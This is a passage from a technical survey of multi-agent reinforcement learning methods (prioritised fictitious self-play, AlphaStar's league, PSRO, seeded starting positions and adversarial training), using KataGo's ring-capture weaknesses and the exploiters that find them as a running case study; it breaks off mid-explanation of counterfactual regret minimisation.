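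Fictitious self-play keeps every past copy of the agent and draws opponents from them with equal probability. The agent learns to respond to the average of its past play, as in Brown's procedure, whose average strategies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. This stops the agent from cycling through the same strategies, but it eventually plays most of its games against opponents it beats almost every time.

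Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, addressed this waste with prioritised fictitious self-play when they trained AlphaStar. The probability that agent $A$ next meets the saved opponent $B$ is

$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates and $f$ turns a win rate into a weight. The default is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which gives no weight to an opponent the agent always beats and the most weight to the hardest one. A larger $p$ concentrates the games on fewer opponents.

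Suppose an agent has 100 saved opponents. It wins 95% of games against each of 99 of them, but only 10% against the last, which exploits a weakness in the agent's play. Equal sampling gives that opponent 1% of the games, and fixing the weakness would raise the agent's average win rate by less than one percentage point. With $p = 2$, the same opponent gets 77% of the games.

This weighting suits a strong agent with a few weaknesses. A weak agent would spend nearly all its time losing to much stronger opponents, so Vinyals and colleagues also use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which gives the most weight to opponents that the agent beats about half the time. In the example, the difficult opponent would get only 2% of the games.

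Neither weighting can add an opponent that the pool lacks. Ananda Kumar used the second one for Exploding Kittens, hoping to give the agents even games. In one set of runs, the agents still won between 66% and 82% of their games late in training. The learner always moved first, so it should have won about 63% of its games against an equal opponent, but most of the pool was weaker than the learner.

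### The AlphaStar league

Past copies can only repeat strategies that the agent once played. AlphaStar's league also contains exploiters that search for new ones. Twelve agents learned at the same time, four for each of StarCraft's three playable races:

| Agent | Number | Training opponents | Reset to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
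| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions if it is losing badly | Every time the league saves a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% of the times the league saves a copy |

A main exploiter resembles the Go exploiters described earlier, except that its target keeps learning. It trains until it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or until it has taken 4 billion steps. The league then saves a frozen copy and resets the exploiter so it can look for a different weakness. While its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against earlier main agents, because an exploiter that always loses learns very little.

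League exploiters look for strategies that no saved player can beat. Neither kind of exploiter has to be a good all-round player. Once an exploiter is frozen, it joins the opponents of the main agents, and if they lose to it, prioritised sampling schedules many rematches. The main agents then train on positions from the exploit, including ones that copies of themselves would almost never reach. The league's 44-day run created almost 900 players.

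### Policy-space response oracles

A league's rules for adding and matching players are largely matters of judgement. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more systematic method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
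2. Use the table to choose a mixture, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Freeze those policies and train a new one against opponents drawn from the mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population. Stop when a new policy no longer gains anything.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors begin with a population that contains only rock. In the first round, the payoff table has a single entry, rock against rock, worth 0. The equilibrium is 100% rock, and the best response, paper, joins the population. In the second round, the table covers rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this small game is 100% paper, and the best response is scissors.

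The population now contains all three actions. The equilibrium of the table is to play each a third of the time, and no response gains anything against that mixture, so the loop stops. Self-play against the latest copy would also go from rock to paper to scissors, but would then return to rock. PSRO stops because its table still includes the earlier policies. The mixture's exploitability stays at the maximum of 1 in both rounds, then drops at once to 0.

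Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are special cases of this loop, which differ only in the mixture:

| Mixture of opponents | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only the policies now being trained | Independent reinforcement learning |
| Only the latest saved policy | Iterated best response |
| All saved policies equally | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

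The equilibrium mixture is the natural choice for finding an equilibrium of the whole game, but it often gives many policies zero probability, so the new policy never trains against them. Lanctot and colleagues warn that the new policy will not generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, the same coverage problem that Cui and Du analysed for fixed datasets. As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues give every policy in the population a minimum probability.

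*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a game of six strategies arranged in a circle to illustrate another problem. Each strategy beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest. Starting from strategy 1, PSRO can add 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, each time putting all its weight on the newest. It would then lose every game to strategy 6, whereas an equal mixture of 1, 3 and 5 would break even against all six. Both are equilibria of the five-strategy table, which doesn't show that the equal mixture is much safer.

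Anytime PSRO would find the safer mixture. While it adjusts the mixture, it also trains an opponent that can use any strategy in the full game, so the mixture moves towards the least exploitable mixture of the policies in the population. Apart from approximation errors, exploitability never rises from one round to the next, whereas in ordinary PSRO it can rise by any amount. Self-Play PSRO also adds a randomised policy in every round. One randomised policy can replace many deterministic ones, just as "choose at random" can replace separate policies for rock, paper and scissors.

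All these methods need a lot of computation in large games. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the payoff table has $K^n$ entries, and each new policy may have to relearn basic skills. It is also hard to know when to stop training a policy. According to *NeuPL* (2022), stopping at a temporary plateau adds a mediocre response and slows the whole process, while waiting too long delays the discovery of strategic cycles.

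NeuPL reduces the resources needed to train a population by storing all the policies in one network, so that they share skills. Liu and colleagues found that this sharing creates its own coverage problem. Training determines a policy's behaviour only in the states it visits. When the network later learns another policy, the earlier one can change in all the other states, so policies trained against it face an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing. Liu and colleagues' version of NeuPL freezes a reference copy during each round and penalises drift from that copy.

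### What "diverse" means

Best responses can resemble each other closely, so some methods reward a new policy for being different as well as for winning:

$$\max_\pi \; u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda\, \text{div}(\pi, \Pi)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the mixture of opponents, $\Pi$ is the existing population, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to diversity. Researchers measure diversity in two main ways. Behavioural diversity compares what policies do, for example how often they visit each position. Payoff diversity compares their results against each member of the population, and a policy counts as different if no mixture of existing policies would produce similar results.

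A Go program that always opens in the top left corner behaves differently from one that always opens in the bottom right, but because the board is symmetrical, both could win and lose against the same opponents. A program that plays like KataGo until it gets a chance to attack a ring of stones may behave almost the same as KataGo, yet get very different results against it.

Behavioural diversity is closer to coverage because it adds new positions to the data, but most of them may not matter. Payoff diversity ignores differences that never affect a result, but it can only measure results against opponents already in the population. McAleer and colleagues add that methods of this kind still produce deterministic responses, so they may need a very large population.

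Developers often add variety by hand instead. AlphaStar's main agents received extra rewards for following the build orders of randomly chosen human games, so their variety was based on strategies that people use. For a later air hockey agent, Orsula filled the starting pool with copies of three agents that had different rewards for scoring goals. One received no reward for scoring and learned only to defend.

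Ananda Kumar tried starting agents from a variety of teachers. One set of agents began as a network that imitated five different learning algorithms and a rule-based program, and another began by imitating six saved versions of a single algorithm. After league training, the second set was clearly stronger, with an average place of 5.4 in the 20-agent playoff, compared with 14.0 for the first. The two sets also trained against different opponents, so the difference in teachers may not explain the gap. In any case, little of the original variety affected play. The varied network used two of its six parts for each decision, and their top moves differed in only 17% of positions.

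### Measured benefits

Lanctot and colleagues measured how badly agents overfit to their training partners. They trained pairs of agents in several separate runs and then mixed the pairs. If $\bar D$ is the average score with the original partner and $\bar O$ the average with partners from other runs, the proportional loss is

$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

In one test, two agents played laser tag in a small maze, each seeing only part of it. An agent earned a point for hitting the other twice, and the target lost no points, so the pair's total score could vary. Agents trained independently lost 34.2% of their score when paired with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO lost 5.5%.

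Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaStar's training separately, in a simplified set-up with one map and one race. They first varied how a main agent chose its opponents, without any exploiters. In the ratings below, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three-quarters of games:

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
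| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current copy, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained only against its current copy reached nearly the top rating but could no longer beat some of its earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented this forgetting but greatly slowed improvement. Mixing the two kinds of opponent avoided both problems, though the agent's rating was barely higher than with ordinary self-play.

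Exploiters made a larger difference:

| League | Rating of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column compares the leagues as whole populations, and a higher figure means a league is harder to exploit. The larger leagues trained more agents, so they presumably also used more computing power, which could explain part of the benefit.

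In the full run, the main agents kept improving against agents that followed particular human strategies and never took part in training. The main exploiters also became less successful. This suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses, or at least fewer that an exploiter could find in the time it had. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) notes that exploiters generally find it harder to discover counter-strategies as league training continues.

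AlphaStar's final agents won 61 of 90 online games and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The agents played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues say these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

Exact exploitability figures come from much smaller games. McAleer and colleagues compared PSRO, Anytime PSRO and Self-Play PSRO on Leduc poker, a small version of Battleship, repeated rock-paper-scissors and the card game Goofspiel. The largest of these games has 18,426 states. Self-Play PSRO reached low exploitability fastest in all four, with a large advantage from the first round in Leduc poker. But it tended to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, so the researchers recommend switching to Anytime PSRO after a while, though they have no principled rule for when.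 Each round took about 800,000 games, although Leduc poker has fewer than 10,000 states.

### When plain self-play does better

Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to get rid of their hands. In Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, two kinds of agent each trained for 320,000 games against their current copy, their past copies or a hand-written program called Smart. The table shows how often they then won against three players of the same type, where an average player would win 25% of games:

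| Agent and training opponents | Against random players | Against greedy players | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, current copy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Policy gradient, past copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Policy gradient, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Value-based, current copy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Value-based, past copies | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Value-based, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

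Training against the current copy gave the best results in every column. It even prepared the agent for Smart better than training against Smart did. Patwa suggests that Smart always leads the game into the same kinds of position, so the agent doesn't see enough other positions to learn well, and that training against past copies uses up games on mistakes the agent has already learned to punish.

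Each result comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so a gap of two or three points could be chance. The result is more convincing because it held for both kinds of agent, and it agrees with AlphaStar's much lower rating when it trained only against past versions. The results show that current-copy play teaches general skill faster on a small budget, but not which agent would be hardest to exploit, because all three test opponents are simple programs that don't look for weaknesses. Patwa expects that a pool might improve robustness over longer training.

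Training against one fixed opponent gave a different result in air hockey. Orsula trained one agent only against the organisers' baseline program and another against a pool of its own frozen copies that initially included the baseline. Over 20 matches, the first agent beat the baseline by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1, and the second beat it by 6.1 to 0.2. When the two agents played each other, the one trained only against the baseline lost by 14.3 to 0.7.

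Neither agent had faced the other before, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The specialist had learned to beat one opponent but had learned little about air hockey in general. Unlike Patwa's agents, it beat its training opponent more heavily than the self-play agent did, perhaps because it trained enough to find a good response.

The Exploding Kittens agents show that a population can contain useful opponents that play too few training games. Two of Ananda Kumar's recipes had the same 30 outside opponents in their pools. The mixed-opponent recipe described earlier guaranteed a share of games against them. The other recipe used only the prioritised weighting to choose opponents, and the agent's own saved copies came to fill most of the pool. The two language models won 7.3% of games against agents from the first recipe and 14.8% against agents from the second.

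The mixed-opponent agents did poorly in the playoff between trained agents, but this trade-off may be avoidable. The playoff champion, which trained without the guarantee, won all 19 of its matches. It also beat the language models in 92.2% of games, compared with 92.8% for the best agent, a difference within the margin of error.

Across all 20 agents, however, a high place in the playoff barely predicted success against the language models. The agents couldn't be put in a single order of strength even against each other, because in 15% of the possible groups of three, each agent beat one of the others and lost to the other. Ananda Kumar ran each recipe with only one random seed, so the ranking of the recipes might be different in another run.

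### How many opponents a population needs

If a game were purely transitive, so that stronger players always beat weaker ones, an agent would need only its current copy as an opponent. *NeuPL* points out that ruling out cycles in a real game would require searching all its strategies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) models a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents how many strategies beat each other in cycles at that level. The paper proves that long cycles exist in a broad class of games that includes Go and StarCraft, and finds the predicted shape in samples of strategies from nine games.

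The spinning top is wide in the middle because moderately skilled players can be good and bad at many different things. It is narrow near the tip because there are few ways to play almost perfectly. If this is right, an agent needs a large and varied population of opponents at middling skill levels and only a few opponents once it is very strong.

The picture also explains what a population must contain for progress to be certain. Take all the strategies in a symmetric zero-sum game and find an equilibrium. The strategies it uses form the highest layer. Remove them, find an equilibrium of what remains to get the next layer, and so on. If $\sigma_L$ is the equilibrium mixture for layer $L$, then

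$$u(\sigma_L, \pi) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ in layer } L \text{ or below}$$

A new strategy that beats every member of layer $L$ also beats the mixture. The inequality rules this out for any strategy in that layer or below, so the new strategy must come from a higher layer. This argument fails if the population is missing even one member of the layer, because the new strategy may then be just another strategy in the same layer's cycle.

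Finding every strategy in a layer could take many training runs. If a layer had 100 strategies and each run found one of them at random, with equal probability, finding them all would take about 520 runs on average. If one of the strategies turned up in only one run out of a million, the average would be at least a million runs.

The cyclic exploit in Go fits this picture badly if height means playing strength. The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats human novices, and human novices beat the exploiter. An equilibrium among only these players must include all of them, so they belong to the same layer even though their ratings are at opposite ends of the scale. KataGo is evidently not near the narrow tip, where training against a few opponents would be enough. The top may still narrow for players much closer to perfect than KataGo.

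A developer who built a population from only highly rated opponents would leave out the Go exploiter, because it plays like a beginner against anyone except its victim. Prioritised sampling would keep it, since the weights depend on how the learning agent does against each opponent, not on the opponent's rating.

### Strategies that no member finds

Prioritised sampling could keep the Go exploiter only if some member of the population had first learned to attack rings. A pool of past KataGo networks would not have contained such a player, because none of them played to set up the trap. PSRO might not find the exploiter either, because its guarantee assumes that step 3 finds a best response whenever one exists. With a neural network and a limited number of games, training may fail to find a better policy even when there is one.

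Vinyals and colleagues describe this difficulty in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly. It would discover that aircraft are useful only by building them and controlling them well through thousands of steps, which random exploration almost never achieves. Adding more agents that explore in the same way would help only a little.

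AlphaStar relied on human games to overcome this. Its agents first learned to imitate the players in 971,000 games, and a penalty in later training kept them from moving too far from human play. In the simplified set-up, training with all the human data gave a rating of 1,540, while training with none gave 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Imitation without reinforcement learning reached 936. Much of the league's variety therefore came from people, and each reset returned its exploiters to the imitation network.

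Exploiters could find more weaknesses if they searched for longer, but training a league already takes a lot of computation. Each of AlphaStar's twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 specialised processors. Bairamian and colleagues report that TLeague, a system with comparable results that uses less computation, still needed 57 days on about 13,000 ordinary processors and 144 graphics processors.

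They propose to speed exploiters up by using the victim's own evaluations. After each action, the exploiter receives the reward

$$r = r_{\text{game}} - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q_V(s', a)$$

where $Q_V(s', a)$ is the victim's estimate of its prospects in the new position $s'$ if it takes action $a$, $\gamma$ is the usual discount on future rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how much the estimate counts. The exploiter thus earns more for reaching positions that the victim thinks are bad for itself. In noughts and crosses and Connect Four, this exploiter learned considerably faster than a standard one.

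The method works well when the victim evaluates its losing positions accurately. KataGo rated its rings as safe until shortly before they were captured, so this reward would have discouraged the exploiter from seeking the positions that beat KataGo. Bairamian and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in Connect Four. When the exploiter relied entirely on an opponent's imperfect evaluations, it failed to learn and lost most of its games. They therefore set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for Connect Four, which left the actual result as the main signal.

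## Changing the starting positions and adding adversarial games

If no agent in a population learns to attack rings in Go, the developers can put rings on the board themselves with seeded starts, which are training games that begin from a chosen position instead of the normal opening. Both copies of the program play on as usual, and the game becomes training data like any other, so nobody has to tell the program which moves are best.

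### What a seeded start changes

Suppose a share $\lambda$ of training games begin from chosen positions, and $\mu(s)$ is the probability that one of these games begins from position $s$. The probability that a training game contains $s$ is then at least

$$(1-\lambda)\,d_\pi(s) + \lambda\,\mu(s)$$

The second term doesn't depend on how the agent plays. In the five-move plan described earlier, ordinary self-play reaches the final position about 1.6 times in ten billion games. If one game in 1,000 starts from that position, the position appears about six million times as often. For an attacker who always carries out the plan, the visitation ratio falls from about six billion to 1,000.

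How early the seeded game begins affects what the network can learn from it. If a ring is already lost, the network can learn to evaluate the ring correctly but not how to save it. An earlier start leaves time to defend, but if both copies of the network evaluate the ring as safe, neither may attack it, and the result will seem to confirm this error.

The starting position therefore has to be close enough to the capture for an ordinary search to find it. In the earlier example, where the network gives each capturing move a probability of 5%, only one visit in 8,000 reaches a capture three moves away. If the capture is two moves away, one visit in 400 reaches it, so a search of 2,000 visits finds it about five times. Once the network evaluates those positions correctly, a search that starts a move earlier can detect the danger without reaching the capture, and the correction can spread to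 earlier positions in the game.

Seeded starts produced large gains in two experiments described earlier, on AlphaZero's chess puzzles and in three of the Overcooked kitchens. In both cases the researchers already had a supply of useful positions.

### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

KataGo's developers tried seeded starts on a much larger scale in 2019, with problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the result of perfect play by both sides. Jane Street describes the problem as involving enormous trades, races between huge groups with no margin for error, and early choices that can matter 100 moves later. People have written several books about the problem without settling it.

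Earlier Go programs had failed on this position because of its strange shapes and finely balanced fights. A rough sense of which group is stronger is enough to win most games, but here a single liberty can change the outcome.

The developers trained the strongest network from KataGo's 19-day run for another week on the same 28 graphics processors. About 30% of the games were ordinary. About 12% began from the problem's first position, and the remaining 58% began from later positions in the problem, taken from human solution attempts and KataGo's own preferred lines.

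The developers chose starting positions so that each move number was about equally likely. Picking evenly from all the candidate positions would have started nearly every game close to the end, because the number of possible variations grows exponentially with each move. They also set the komi in each starting position to the value that KataGo currently estimated would make the game even, with a little random variation. A single point could then decide the game, which suited a problem about the exact score.

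The developers included ordinary games to preserve KataGo's general ability. At first, half the games started from the problem, but those games supplied less than half of the training data because they began on a partly full board and were therefore short. Without ordinary games, a network can lose general ability. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes one that trained for a few months only on 9×9 boards. It is probably among the strongest at that size but can no longer evaluate other sizes accurately.

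During the week, KataGo kept switching between known human solutions. It rediscovered the guzumi, one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution, only in the last few days. By the end it could distinguish positions that differed by one liberty in the major fights, and it found what look like mistakes in human analysis. It also suggested new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, whereas KataGo's had White winning by 1 or 2.

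KataGo's estimates in a few lines were still far from what deeper analysis showed, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to find the right move. A contributor known as Friday9i later trained a larger network on the problem for close to a year. That work, together with extensive human analysis, led to discoveries that the first week of seeded training had not produced.

This was one informal run, and many of its starting positions relied on centuries of human study. Training from the first position alone might have been much slower or might have got stuck. The run also used about 196 processor-days on a single problem. Jane Street asks whether there is a way to prepare a program for constructed problems that takes less computation than training on each one individually.

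### Choosing positions automatically

For most weaknesses, nobody has a list of positions to start from. Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit collects starting positions during training. Each game begins from the normal opening with a fixed probability, and otherwise from a random position in an archive. One version of the archive stores positions from past games. Another stores positions from the search tree, so a game can begin after a move that the program considered but didn't play.

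Go-Exploit reached more distinct positions than AlphaZero, especially late in the game. Its games were also shorter, so the same amount of data contained more game results. In 9×9 Go, it completed about twice as many games per training step. Its value estimates were more accurate even in games from the normal opening, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on. Their average squared error was between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero.

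A third of the way through training, the versions of Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of their 9×9 Go games against AlphaZero. By the end, they won 64% to 67%, which means that much of the benefit was faster learning. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) also saw the early lead shrink. At the end of their runs, Go-Exploit was 20 rating points above AlphaZero in Othello but 20 below it in 9×9 Go and 38 below it in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They suggest that random positions are useful while the program misjudges most of them, but that the archive later contains mostly positions it already judges well.

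KataGo's surprise weighting, mentioned earlier, avoids treating all positions alike. The developers added it just before the run on problem 120. It compares the search's visit shares $q$ with the network's probabilities $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose a position has two moves, and the search spends 60% of its visits on one of them. If the network gave that move a 50% probability, the surprise is 0.02. If the network gave it 1%, the surprise is 2.09, about 100 times as much. Surprise determines only about half of the training weight. If the other half is shared equally among all positions, a position with ten times the average surprise gets 5.5 times the weight it would get without surprise weighting.

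Tsai and colleagues apply a similar idea to starting positions. They define the regret of the position at move $t$ as the average squared difference between the search's estimates $V$ from then on and the final result $z$:

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V(s_i)-z\bigr)^2$$

Half of all games start from a small store of high-regret positions. A position with twice the regret of another is 1,024 times as likely to be chosen, so training concentrates on the few with the highest regret. When the program learns to handle a position, the regret of that position falls and a new one can replace it. In 9×9 Go, the average regret of stored positions fell from 0.66 when they entered the store to 0.30 when they left.

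This method finished 70 to 84 rating points above AlphaZero in the three games. Further training with regret-based starts also improved a strong 9×9 network that had nearly stopped improving, raising its win rate against a KataGo network of similar size from 69.3% to 78.2%. The same amount of extra training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit made no meaningful difference.

Both papers measure playing strength rather than exploitability, and their methods might not find the ring weakness. A ring that both copies rate as safe would usually have a regret close to zero, because neither copy attacks it. Surprise weighting has the same limitation when the search agrees with the network. Either method could make better use of a ring that someone else had put on the board, because the capture would then be a large surprise.

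### Choosing environments and opponents together

In some games, the environment varies as well as the starting position. An open arena may be hardest against an opponent that attacks directly, and winding corridors against one that defends. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) therefore chooses the environment and the opponent as a pair.

Their measure of regret is the gap between the best possible result and the agent's own. The best possible result is usually unknown, so the method has to estimate it. They illustrate the need for pairs with these regrets:

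| Opponent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The agent's worst weakness is against opponent A in environment 1, where its regret is 0.6, even though neither has an especially high average regret. Environment 3 and opponent C have the highest averages, but together they give a regret of only 0.4.

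MAESTRO keeps frozen copies of the agent as opponents. For each copy, it stores the environments in which the current agent has the highest regret against that copy. It usually picks the opponent whose stored environments include the one with the highest regret overall, though every copy has a minimum chance of being picked. The agent then either trains in one of that opponent's stored environments or tries a new random one, which MAESTRO stores if its regret is high enough.

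Samvelyan and colleagues tested this on laser tag in mazes and on two-car racing, using 13 mazes and 21 racetracks designed by people, with opponents trained by six other methods. MAESTRO agents did best overall in both games. On a sample of four mazes and three tracks, they even beat specialists that had trained only on those mazes or tracks for the same number of updates.

MAESTRO also has a theoretical guarantee that, if training reaches equilibrium and the players can see the whole game, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy in every environment in the training distribution. When training will reach equilibrium is an open question. MAESTRO can find new mazes that give the agent trouble, but its opponents are all past copies of the agent, so it has no exploiters to look for strategies that the agent has never played.

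### Adding rings to KataGo's training

KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start some training games in December 2022, after the cyclic exploit became known. At first, 0.08% of training games started from hand-written positions based on the original exploiter's games. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring.

This worked against the original exploiter, which could no longer win. Tseng and colleagues then trained new exploiters against later networks. The table includes the earlier results for comparison:

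| KataGo network | Exploiter | Visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no seeded rings | Original ring exploiter | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift exploiter | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | New ring exploiter | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring exploiter | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring exploiter | 4,096 | 75% |
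| May 2024 | Large-ring exploiter | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift exploiter and the new ring exploiter to the seeded games. By May, the gift exploiter's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues responded by training an older ring exploiter for another 293 V100 days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The exploiter learned to build a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

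Seeding had evidently taught KataGo to handle particular rings but not rings in general. The share of seeded games was tiny compared with the 70% in the run on problem 120, so the result does not show how much seeding could achieve. KataGo's developers also had to keep the network strong at ordinary Go, which most of its users care about more.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive defence by alternating between training an exploiter and training KataGo to beat it. They started with the June 2022 network and the original exploiter. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. They then trained a new exploiter against the updated KataGo.

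Adversarial games made up 18% of the games but supplied about 10% of the data, because KataGo learned only from its own moves in those games and from both sides' moves in self-play. In preliminary tests, a share of 20% or more often badly weakened KataGo's normal play, while 5% or less slowed its progress against the exploiter.

KataGo quickly learned each defence and then won more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept its earlier defences, because its training window was large enough to hold the games from every round. But it got worse at normal play, and the final network lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. The adversarial games may not be the only reason, since Tseng and colleagues also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training to simplify the experiment.

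The ninth exploiter still won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained an exploiter that had never played any of the intermediate networks. It started from an early, non-cyclic version of the original exploiter but learned to attack rings. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

This exploiter leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture and surrounds a ring of KataGo's stones held together by pairs with a gap between them. Such pairs normally connect reliably, because if the opponent blocks one side of the gap, the other is still open. Finally, the exploiter threatens to split one of the pairs. KataGo fills the gap, which uses up its last liberty, and loses the entire ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exploiter stones.

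### Why new attacks keep working

A fixed exploiter is easy to defend against because it plays almost the same attack every time. For example, the new ring exploiter from December 2023 nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. Every loss to such an exploiter calls for the same correction, and the correct reply is often simple. Over the nine rounds, training the defences took 282 V100 days and training the exploiters took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

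The same repetition narrows what KataGo learns. KataGo can learn that a certain inner shape is dangerous without learning a better way to judge rings, because either one gives the right answer in nearly all the new training games. Counting liberties raised the same problem earlier, with two rules that usually agree, but the data now contains thousands of rings that look alike.

Very many other rings are possible. Over the nine rounds, the exploiters varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it, which might be a large group, a tiny diamond, or a group with several single stones that the players could keep recapturing. KataGo had to learn to defend against these rings more or less separately, whereas a person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others.

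If defending against one variant also protected KataGo from 5% of the variants that still work, then $0.95^9$, or 63%, would still work after nine rounds. Reducing that to 1% would take about 90 rounds, and an attacker would still need to find only one of the remaining variants. If each exploiter took as much compute as the nine did on average, training 90 would take about 51,000 V100 days, compared with roughly 41,500 for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024.

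### Whether the defences are making progress

Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defences make attacks harder but that attackers still have the advantage. They point out that even an amateur could avoid the mistakes KataGo makes.

The evidence that attacks are taking more compute to train is mixed. In the first of the nine rounds, the exploiter needed 238 V100 days to progress to opponents using 1,024 visits. The fifth round's exploiter had only reached opponents using 32 visits after 862 V100 days. But the ninth exploiter also beat all the earlier networks, so some of the exploiters in between had probably just got stuck on poor strategies. In KataGo's main training, the large-ring exploiter needed 293 V100 days of new training, compared with 1,098 for the ring exploiter before it, and it won more often.

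Search is a more promising defense, though an incomplete one. The exploiter that won 81% of games at 512 visits almost never won at 4,096, and further training had stopped helping. Another separately trained exploiter fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. By contrast, the original exploiter still won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo at 10 million visits. But the ninth exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 512 visits, won 42% of games at 65,536.

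Attacks also seem to have become harder for people to copy. Pelrine had beaten the undefended KataGo at 100,000 visits. Against the December 2023 network, according to FAR AI, his gift attack worked only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the new ring exploiter's strategy at 512 visits. To distract KataGo, he had to arrange the position so that his last threat against the ring also captured something valuable nearby. He found the large-ring strategy much easier, winning at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, and did not reach a visit count at which it stopped working.

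KataGo's developers continued to correct blind spots through 2025. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing foolishly on purpose, even after giving them nine stones, as 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*. That sounds like Pelrine's earlier win with the same handicap. Ke did not name a version or describe a test, so his remark is weak evidence about the latest networks.

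Tseng and colleagues are right to be pessimistic about the defences they tested, but those defences covered few kinds of ring. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, and that the main obstacle is the resources needed to find them. Training an attacker against many defenders at once might help. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that this produces more varied attacks on language models.

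For rings, a program could use fewer resources by generating them at random, with different sizes, inner shapes and numbers of liberties, much as Jha and colleagues generated kitchens for Overcooked. Memorising particular shapes would then help KataGo less. But a ring generator would not address the gift error, which nobody knew to look for until an exploiter found it.

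## Equilibrium-seeking algorithms and corrections made during play

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the main method for solving poker, can find such gaps without an exploiter because it goes over every situation either player could face, including those that wouldn't arise between the current players. In each situation, it calculates what every legal action would have earned, including actions that neither player currently uses.

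### One regret update

Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. A player may then bet one more chip, and if the other player calls, the higher card wins.

CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action in every situation. Regret is how much better the action would have done than the player's current strategy. In one round, the regret for action $a$ in situation $I$ is

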